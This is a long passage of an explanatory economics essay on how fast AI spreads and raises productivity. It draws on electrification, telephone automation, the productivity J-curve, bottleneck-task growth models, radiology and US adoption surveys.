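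The reasons tractors spread slowly apply better to AI. Suppose an AI tool costs $100 and saves a worker ten hours each month. It is worth $400 to an employer who pays $40 an hour, but only $40 to one who pays $4, so the second employer is right not to buy it. Better tools would save more hours, so more employers would buy them, as happened with tractors. A monthly subscriber can switch to a better model when one appears, whereas a farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 was stuck with it. But a company that builds its own systems around one model risks being similarly stuck.

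Countries already differ in how intensively they use AI. Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 in Singapore, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. These figures cover only Claude, so the differences in overall AI use may be larger or smaller.

Hybrid corn had to be bred for local conditions, while only some uses of AI need similar tailoring. A general chatbot works much the same in Iowa and Alabama, but a hospital or an insurer may need a version that works with its own records and rules. For such uses, adoption still starts only once a supplier finds the market worth entering.

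### Technologies missing from the averages

Histories of diffusion mostly cover technologies that succeeded. Every innovation in Mansfield's study eventually reached all the large firms in its industry, and Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. These samples leave out products that almost no one ever adopted, so they make high adoption look more certain than it was in advance. They can also make lags look too short, because they omit technologies that have gone decades without spreading widely but may still do so.

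A sample of technologies that spread widely would leave out telework centres, because hardly anyone used them. AI as a whole is past the stage at which it could disappear like that, but many particular uses could still fail to catch on, such as agents that negotiate contracts for companies. Suppose a use has a 50% chance of catching on, and would take 15 years to reach 80% of firms if it did. Expected adoption in year 15 is then about 40% of firms, even if the 15-year estimate is exactly right.

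## Reorganising work around a new technology

A diffusion curve shows how many firms have adopted a technology, but a firm can own a technology for decades before gaining much from it. Some American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, yet manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. Economists attribute much of this delay, and a similar one with computers, to the need for *complementary investment*, or spending on redesigned processes, training, data and organisation. Without it, a new technology brings little benefit.

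### Electric motors in old and new factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts down to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another arrangement. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

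The first factories to electrify replaced only the steam engine and kept the old shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one electric motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Manufacturers then began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. This "group drive" typically used 20% to 25% less coal than a central steam engine. But energy was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the savings were at most 0.75% of total costs.

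The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying materials. They could also put cranes overhead and construct lighter buildings. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. These were probably some of the best cases, since manufacturers with disappointing results had less reason to report them.

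Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) compares this with manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined), which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

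David and Wright argue that firms had been reluctant to scrap serviceable factories designed for steam or water power. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, they could design them for unit drive from the start. But electricity had also become cheaper, and industrial wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to prices in about ten years, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Firms therefore had more reason to save labour, however they powered their machines. Damron (2025) reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

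### What newer data show

Damron followed cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not. They installed more spindles and more power per worker, but this explains little of the gain. They did not switch to more valuable cloth or run more night shifts. Damron concludes that rearranging the machines was important, although his records don't show factory layouts. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, which fits David and Wright's account, but better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

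Reorganisation may have taken much less time than the national figures suggest. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) covers industries in large American cities between 1890 and 1940. The researchers reasoned that cheap electricity should help industries that use a lot of power more than those that use little. They therefore compared the productivity gap between the two groups in counties near early hydroelectric plants with the gap elsewhere.

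By 1900, productivity was already growing faster in energy-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants. By 1920, being near a plant had added about 10% to the productivity growth of high-energy industries relative to low-energy ones. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the energy-intensive industries near plants also had more capital, a different mix of skills and a wider range of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the long delay that earlier researchers had described.

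Most factories may therefore have spent much of the delay waiting for cheap power and relatively little learning to use it. Consistent with this, Damron found that outside the textile industry, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 km away. This changes the usual lesson for AI, because a long national lag doesn't show that each adopter needs decades to reorganise.

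### Practices that depend on each other

Reorganising one step at a time can be unprofitable for a firm even when the complete change would be profitable. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed this idea in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), which argues that a firm's practices can make each other more profitable. Suppose a furniture maker is considering whether to buy machines that switch quickly between products, and whether to make furniture to order instead of in large batches. Its annual profit depends on which combination it chooses.

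| | Large batches | Made to order |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | $10 million | $8 million |
| Flexible machines | $9 million | $13 million |

If the company buys flexible machines but keeps making large batches, its annual profit falls from $10 million to $9 million, because it has paid for flexibility it doesn't use. If it makes furniture to order on the old machines, profit falls to $8 million, because workers spend hours resetting them. If it makes both changes, profit rises to $13 million. Flexible machines and making to order are complements because the machines add $5 million to profit when the company makes to order but reduce it by $1 million when it doesn't.

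A manager who tests the two changes separately will reject both, even if each test is accurate. A pilot of an AI tool can mislead a company in the same way if the company changes nothing else around the tool. But a failed pilot is not evidence that a larger change would succeed, because the two separate tests would have given the same results even if the figure for doing both had been $7 million.

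### Why AT&T kept its telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) examines why this took so long at a company that had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and knew the technology well. Some smaller companies took even longer. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) dates the country's last manual switchboard to 1991.

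Some of the delay was technical. When AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no real savings and no improvement in service. By about 1917 the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy. The company then recommended them for local calls in large cities, where it expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers in trouble. Before AT&T could replace them, it had to find other ways to do all this. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, teach customers to dial and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers on the dial to let them dial the start of the name.

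Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an *integral task*, meaning a task that enters into many of a firm's other activities. In their model, each activity combines the integral task with one task of its own. Automating both tasks saves *α*, half of it from each. Using the same technology for both, whether manual or automatic, saves a further *β*, because the two tasks fit together. An activity would cost 1 without any of these savings. With *α* at 0.2 and *β* at 0.15, its cost is:

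| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Only the integral task | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 |

Automating only the integral task raises costs here, even if the equipment is free, as it does whenever *β* is more than half of *α*. Automating everything lowers running costs, but the firm has to pay to convert every activity, so it needs enough customers to recover the expense. Better equipment, which raises *α*, can make either step profitable.

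Automation saved AT&T much more in large cities than in small ones, which helps explain why the company took another 60 years to finish automating. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so manual switching was much harder to run in large cities. An exchange with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million possible connections, while a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly automated, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

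Changes in the workforce fit this account. After smaller cities switched to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies employed more electrical engineers, mechanics and managers. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and competition might have made it move faster. But regulation gave it a reason to buy equipment, since it could use the expense to justify higher prices. In Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, the transition from the first automatic exchange to the last manual one took 64 and 79 years respectively.

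Many tasks are not integral in this sense. A bank can use AI to flag suspicious card payments without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross note that AI has spread relatively quickly in such uses. They expect slower adoption in areas such as drug discovery, where one task affects many others.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Firms had similar trouble with computers. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that, among large American firms, computers contributed more to productivity in those that had also reorganised work, for example by giving teams more authority. These firms also employed more skilled workers. This evidence is weaker than an experiment in showing that reorganising caused the gains, because well-managed firms may be better both at using computers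 and at reorganising.

Reorganisation also distorts the productivity statistics. If a company buys a computer, statisticians count it as investment. If its staff spend a month redesigning their work around the computer, statisticians usually count the wages as an ordinary cost and miss the lasting value of the redesign. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show that measured productivity growth is then too low at first and too high later, a pattern they call the J-curve.

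A simple version needs only one equation. Suppose a company's 100 workers would make 100 units of goods a year if none of them worked on redesign. Measured productivity, in goods per worker, is then

*M* = (100 + *r* × *H* − *I*) ÷ 100

*I* is the output that the company gives up this year because staff are busy redesigning their work. *H* is the total it gave up for this in earlier years, and *r* is the annual return on that investment. With a return of 20%, the figures might look like this:

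| Year | Redesign this year (*I*) | Redesign in earlier years (*H*) | Goods made | Change in measured productivity since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 96 | −4% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 94.8 | −5.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 96 | −4% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 99.2 | −0.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 104 | +4% |

Complete accounts would show no change in total factor productivity in any year. In year 2 they would count the 6 units of redesign as output and the 0.8 units of services from earlier redesign as an input, so output and inputs would both be 100.8. In year 5 the extra 4 units of goods are a return on past investment, so output and inputs would both be 104. Measured productivity is too low as long as *I* is larger than *r* × *H*.

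Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017, after adjusting for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software. The corresponding gap in year 2 of the example is 5.5%. The 15.9% is a difference in level that built up over many years, so it adds far less than that to growth in any one year. The estimate is also quite uncertain, because nobody recorded most of this investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer its value from companies' stock-market value, which can also be high for other reasons, such as a lack of competition.

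### Early evidence for AI

Some manufacturers have had a J-curve with AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by Kristina McElheran and co-authors, used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 and found that American manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity and profit at first. The losses were concentrated among older businesses, some of which had also abandoned structured management practices. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster later on, but this finding leaves out any that closed in the meantime. The manufacturers studied also adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, and fitting a machine-vision system into a production line may take longer than introducing a chatbot in an office.

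An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and McElheran examined predictive analytics, software that forecasts things such as demand or machine failures. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the study found that a company's benefit from the software depended on its production strategy, its other investment in information technology and its workers' education.

The timing of the computer J-curve gives a rough idea of when AI might affect national productivity. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a July 2026 analysis in which Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs compared industries after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. Computing modestly reduced productivity for the first four years, and the gains became statistically significant only after eight. They peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If AI followed the same schedule from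 the release of ChatGPT in 2022, clear gains would appear in about 2030 and peak in about 2034.

Reorganisation caused only part of the delay with computers. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment were expensive throughout the 1980s, and the internet became valuable only once enough people used it. Companies that adopt AI already have the internet, so they may not have to wait as long.

But Goldman Sachs thinks reorganisation was the largest obstacle in the computer era. It estimates that every dollar spent on hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and new ways of working. Spending on reorganisation rose sharply only in the mid-1990s, and the industries that spent the most on it gained more than those that had bought computers first. Investment in AI hardware is growing faster than investment in computers grew at the same stage, while spending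 on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly. If this continues, AI's gains could come later than 2030, unless AI does much of the reorganising itself.

### What would count against a J-curve

People can use the J-curve to excuse any lack of results, but researchers can test some of the theory's other predictions before the predicted boom is supposed to happen.

A J-curve can hide only a limited amount of productivity, because in the equation measured output falls short of its true level by at most *I*, the value of this year's redesign. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the Atlanta Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, which implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026, or a little under 1% of US GDP. Even if the official statistics missed all of it, they would understate this year's output by less than 1%. The survey may have missed some of the time that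 staff spend experimenting, but redesign could be hiding a 5% gain in output from AI only if the spending were several times as large.

Companies that have redesigned their work should also do better in later years than similar companies that bought the same AI tools and changed little else. If both groups still have the same results after many years, the need to reorganise was probably not what held them back. New companies provide another test because they have no old system to replace. Those that organise their work around AI from the start should have a shallower dip than older competitors. McElheran and co-authors found that losses were concentrated among older businesses, which fits this prediction.

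National productivity could also barely move at first because AI is so far worth using for only a few purposes, even if its users gain immediately. Fiszbein and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened with electricity. Researchers need to follow individual companies to tell this simpler explanation from a J-curve. Adopters' measured productivity should fall before it rises if there is a J-curve, whereas a small number of adopters should gain early if the simpler explanation is right.

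Forecasters can also commit to dates in advance. On Peng's schedule, the industries that adopted AI first should show clear gains by the early 2030s. If they have spent heavily on redesigning their work and still show no gains by 2034, the computer J-curve was a poor guide to AI. Forecasters would then need new evidence to move the expected gains to 2040, such as signs that the companies had started their redesign later than it seemed.

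## How the tasks left to people limit the gain

Even after a firm reorganises all its work around AI, some of that work may take as long as before. A *bottleneck task* is an unautomated task that limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. Economists who expect modest growth from AI and those who expect explosive growth often use similar models, and differ mainly over how long these bottlenecks will last.

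### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a hypothetical firm of building surveyors spends ten hours on each job, six writing the report and four visiting the building. If AI makes the writing five times faster, a job takes 5.2 hours and the same staff can do 1.92 times as many. If the writing took no time at all, each job would still take four hours, so output could rise only 2.5 times. For any job that needs its tasks in fixed proportions,

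gain in output = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

where *s* is the share of working time that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 5 | 100 | Unlimited |

Speeding up the first 9% of a job can raise output by at most 10%, but extending the speedup from 90% of the job to 99% raises the limit on output from 10 times the original level to 100 times. A forecaster who expects AI to take over 99% of a job will set that limit five times too high if the true figure is 95%.

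The last part of automation can also take a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Chad Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after some of them finished a US government desert race in 2005.

The formula assumes that the surveyors use the time they save to visit more buildings, and that customers want the extra surveys. If customers don't, the firm produces no more than before and needs fewer surveyors.

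### When firms can do without the slow task

Fixed proportions are an extreme case, because the surveyors might replace some visits with a longer report based on photographs. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which is higher the more readily firms and customers shift towards whatever becomes cheaper. The general formula is

gain in output = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*^(*σ* − 1))^(1 ÷ (*σ* − 1))

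When *σ* is 0, this formula is the same as the first. When *σ* is 1, the gain is *k*^*s*. The table shows the results if AI speeds up 60% of the work.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Gain if 5 times faster | Gain at unlimited speed | Share of spending on the faster tasks, if 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 40% |
| 1 | 2.6 | Unlimited | 60% |
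| 2 | 3.4 | Unlimited | 88% |

The gain has a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is below 1. At 1 or above, enough of the faster task can make up for any shortage of the slower one. The elasticity makes a moderate difference to the gain when AI is five times faster than people, and an enormous one as AI's speed increases without limit.

The last column shows what economists call *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. If the elasticity is below 1, the industries that improve fastest take a shrinking share of spending, and the slow ones come to dominate the economy. Farming and manufacturing have both shrunk this way. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what an economy does well.

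Computers fit the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income going to the owners of computer equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If the elasticity were above 1, that share should have risen.

### When one bad task spoils the rest

A task can also limit output because people do it badly rather than slowly. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

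In the O-ring model, the quality of a job is the product of the qualities of its tasks. If a job has ten tasks and a worker does each one correctly 95% of the time, the job succeeds only 60% of the time. Improving one task also raises the job's success rate more when the other tasks are done better. If nine tasks each have a quality of 95%, raising the tenth from 80% to 90% adds about 6 percentage points to the success rate. If AI has brought the other nine to 99%, the same improvement adds about 9 points.

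In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that workers can put the time they save into the remaining tasks and do them better. Suppose a job has three tasks, and a day's output is worth $1,000 if all three are perfect. The worker's quality at each task equals the share of the day spent on it. A machine can do any task with a quality of 0.8 and costs $250 a day.

| Machines | Quality of the three tasks | Value of output | Value after paying for machines |
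|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 | $37 | $37 |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | $200 | −$50 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 | $640 | $140 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | $512 | −$238 |

One machine alone loses money, but two together are profitable, as with the furniture maker's two changes. Adoption can therefore jump even if the machines improve gradually. A third machine would reduce output even if it were free, because the worker does the last task better than a machine would.

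Pay can rise too. If machines were free, the worker would add $128 a day to what three machines could produce alone, so the firm could pay up to that much, compared with $37 before it had any machines. But if the machines' quality rose to 99%, the worker would add less than $10. Chad Jones similarly contrasts radiologists, whose wages can rise when AI does 75% of their tasks, with Uber drivers, whose wages fall if it does all of theirs.

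Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of exposure overstate how many workers AI will displace, because these measures add up tasks as if each were independent. The order of the tasks also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to do several consecutive steps, and does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. AI adoption can therefore differ considerably between two jobs with the same exposure.

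### Growth when machines take over one task after another

Aghion and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks left to people falls towards zero, yet growth stays steady and labour keeps about two thirds of income. Workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which stay expensive, while automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them. This might explain why growth was fairly stable during a century of automation, although growth speeds up under other assumptions.

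Automating research could have a larger effect, because new ideas raise output everywhere. If AI takes over some research tasks but no more after that, Aghion and colleagues expect a one-time gain in knowledge but no lasting increase in growth, at least if ideas get harder to find. If AI keeps taking over more tasks, growth is permanently faster. If it takes over all of them, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Output in a real economy can't become infinite, so this result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

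Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But most of the benefit of automation so far has come from giving machines new tasks. By their estimate, if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, total factor productivity in private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth up to 2023.

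The estimate rests on weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each period. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of the machines' yearly advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

They also calculate what would happen if AI did certain tasks in unlimited quantity. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred value of 0.3. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP.

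| Elasticity (*σ*) | Gain in GDP if the output of all other tasks stays the same | Gain if the freed time moves to other tasks without loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The first column of gains follows Jones and Tonetti, who hold the output of the other tasks fixed. The second uses the general formula above, in which people move to the tasks that still require human work. The actual gain would probably fall in between, since an accountant can't immediately start working as an electrician. With an elasticity of 0.3, the choice of assumption changes the gain about fourfold, so the 19% is not an upper limit on what AI could add by automating cognitive work.

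Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Jones's slides from May 2026 raise that growth rate to 13%. In this faster future, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

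### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine eventually adds less. This limit disappears if machines can do every task.

Suppose a fully automated economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year, and produces 40 cents of output a year for every dollar of machines. Its stock of machines and its output then both grow by 3% a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). If better technology doubles the output per dollar of machines, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. If AI also does the research, these doublings can come faster and faster.

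Erdil and Besiroglu also think bottlenecks are a weak objection, even if some are permanent. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, unlimited automation of 95% of the work raises output 20-fold. If that took 20 years, the economy would grow by 16% a year before slowing down. They consider explosive growth by the end of this century about as likely as not, but only if AI automates nearly everything.

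Other models lead to similar conclusions even with some bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti list Korinek and Suh among the economists who show that explosive growth could follow if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which advances in one technology help researchers in others, and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that the last tasks always take a long time to automate, but growth can explode anyway while wages stagnate.

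### What the two sides disagree about

Estimates of the elasticity support those who expect bottlenecks. A review of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the usual estimates include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines. But a low elasticity limits growth only while some essential tasks improve slowly. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, argues that the low elasticity will stop mattering once people no longer do those tasks.

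The speed of automation is therefore more important, and past data are less informative about it. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. How long it would take to reduce this to 5% depends on the share of the remaining tasks that firms automate each year:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Years to go from 19% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business, at the start of the simulation) | 79 |
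| 4% (computer industry, at the start of the simulation) | 33 |
| 20% (hypothetical) | 7 |

The historical record does not support a rate of 20%, but Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they show little or no effect of current AI. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots that match human workers by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. That forecast rests largely on AI's progress at tasks done on a computer, but many of the remaining tasks are physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Robots' progress at such jobs would be better evidence for that forecast than another high score on a mathematics test.

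Nobody knows whether some essential tasks will always need a person, and economic statistics may not show the answer for a long time. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of the tasks forever.

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton later said he had been speaking only about analysing images. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures.

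AI has become very good at parts of the image analysis. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though this could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

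Even a saving of that size has a limited effect on the whole job. If reading took up 60% of a radiologist's time, cutting reading time by 44% would let her handle 1.36 times as many patients, compared with 1.79 times if reading were her whole job. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that other AI tools, which detect problems and sort urgent cases, can slow down radiologists, who must then check which findings are real.

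The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, compared with 55% at the Mayo Clinic. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists were still in demand in November and that the San Francisco Bay Area had about 600 fewer imaging technologists than expected for its size.

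Chad Jones attributes the rise in radiologists' numbers and pay to bottleneck tasks, but these can't explain all of it. Suppose reading scans is 60% of the job and AI takes over all of the reading. If the number of patients stayed the same, hospitals would still need radiologists for the other tasks, but only 40% as many.

Employment can grow while each radiologist gets more done only if demand grows faster than productivity. If AI and other improvements had made radiologists 20% more productive over the decade, the amount of work would have had to increase by 32% for their number to rise by 10%. An ageing population and wider health insurance created some of the extra demand, and would have done so without AI. Faster and cheaper scans may also have created some. Pay is equally hard to interpret, because a shortage of radiologists would raise it even if AI had made none of their tasks more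 valuable.

Regulation keeps people doing work that AI might otherwise take over. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI system missed a tumour. A hospital therefore has little reason to let AI read scans alone, even where it is accurate enough. Unlike a gap in AI's abilities, this limit could disappear quickly if the law changed.

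Breast screening in Europe may soon help separate these causes. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that Vara's system received European certification in September to report on normal screening scans without a radiologist. If clinics there start to need fewer radiologists for the same number of women, the rules were holding back automation; if not, the other tasks or the difficult scans were the limit. In the United States, the effects may appear first in breast radiologists' pay. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg notes that their pay now depends mainly on how much work they do, so AI that reads scans alone could change it sharply.

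## AI use and its economic effects so far

Several surveys now track AI use across whole economies. Their estimates of US adoption at the end of 2025 are 18%, 41% and 78%. These figures differ partly because the surveys count different things, and partly because their results differ even when they count the same thing. Estimates of how deeply people use AI and how much it has affected the economy vary less, and by most measures both are still modest.

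### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025, the bureau broadened the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could now say yes, and the national rate rose to about 18%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the new wording more than doubled the rate among manufacturers.

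Adoption hardly moved from December to early May, staying between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached 24.6% of businesses by the two weeks ending on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to that date by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Average adoption ranged from 21.1% among firms with five to nine employees to 40.7% among those with at least 250.

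Only about a tenth of the businesses respond, so the rate could be wrong if businesses that use AI are more or less willing to reply than others. The wording has also changed again. Since 19 October the questionnaire has called AI "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. In one by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The monthly survey on working from home by Barrero and colleagues also shows a rise since December 2024. Hybrid workers use AI most, and people who work entirely on site use it least. Hybrid workers also earn the most, so their greater use of AI may reflect the kind of job they have more than where they do it. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that some recent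 research shows a decline in workplace AI use.

Bick, Blandin and Deming also compare the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, about 53% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, at work or outside it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, this is well above early adoption of the other two technologies, counting from the IBM PC in 1981 and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995.

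The comparison favors AI because families had to buy a computer before they could use one at home, whereas most people already owned a device that could open ChatGPT, which was free. Personal computers existed before 1981, so an earlier starting date would make their adoption look even slower. The 53% figure is also uncertain, because the same index includes a Microsoft estimate that only 28.3% of Americans used AI in the second half of 2025.

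### Why the surveys disagree

Allen's note compares the Census figure with figures from the worker survey and an Atlanta Fed survey of senior executives. The 32% in this table comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses extra questions in the Census survey.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census) | 18% | December 2025 |
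| Workers whose firm uses AI (Census) | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work (worker survey) | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models (executive survey) | 54% | November 2025 |
| Workers whose firm uses AI (executive survey) | 78% | November 2025 |

An adoption rate that counts every firm equally mostly reflects small firms. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the rate. Allen thinks this difference in weighting, together with the different samples, probably explains a considerable part of the gap between 18% and 78%.

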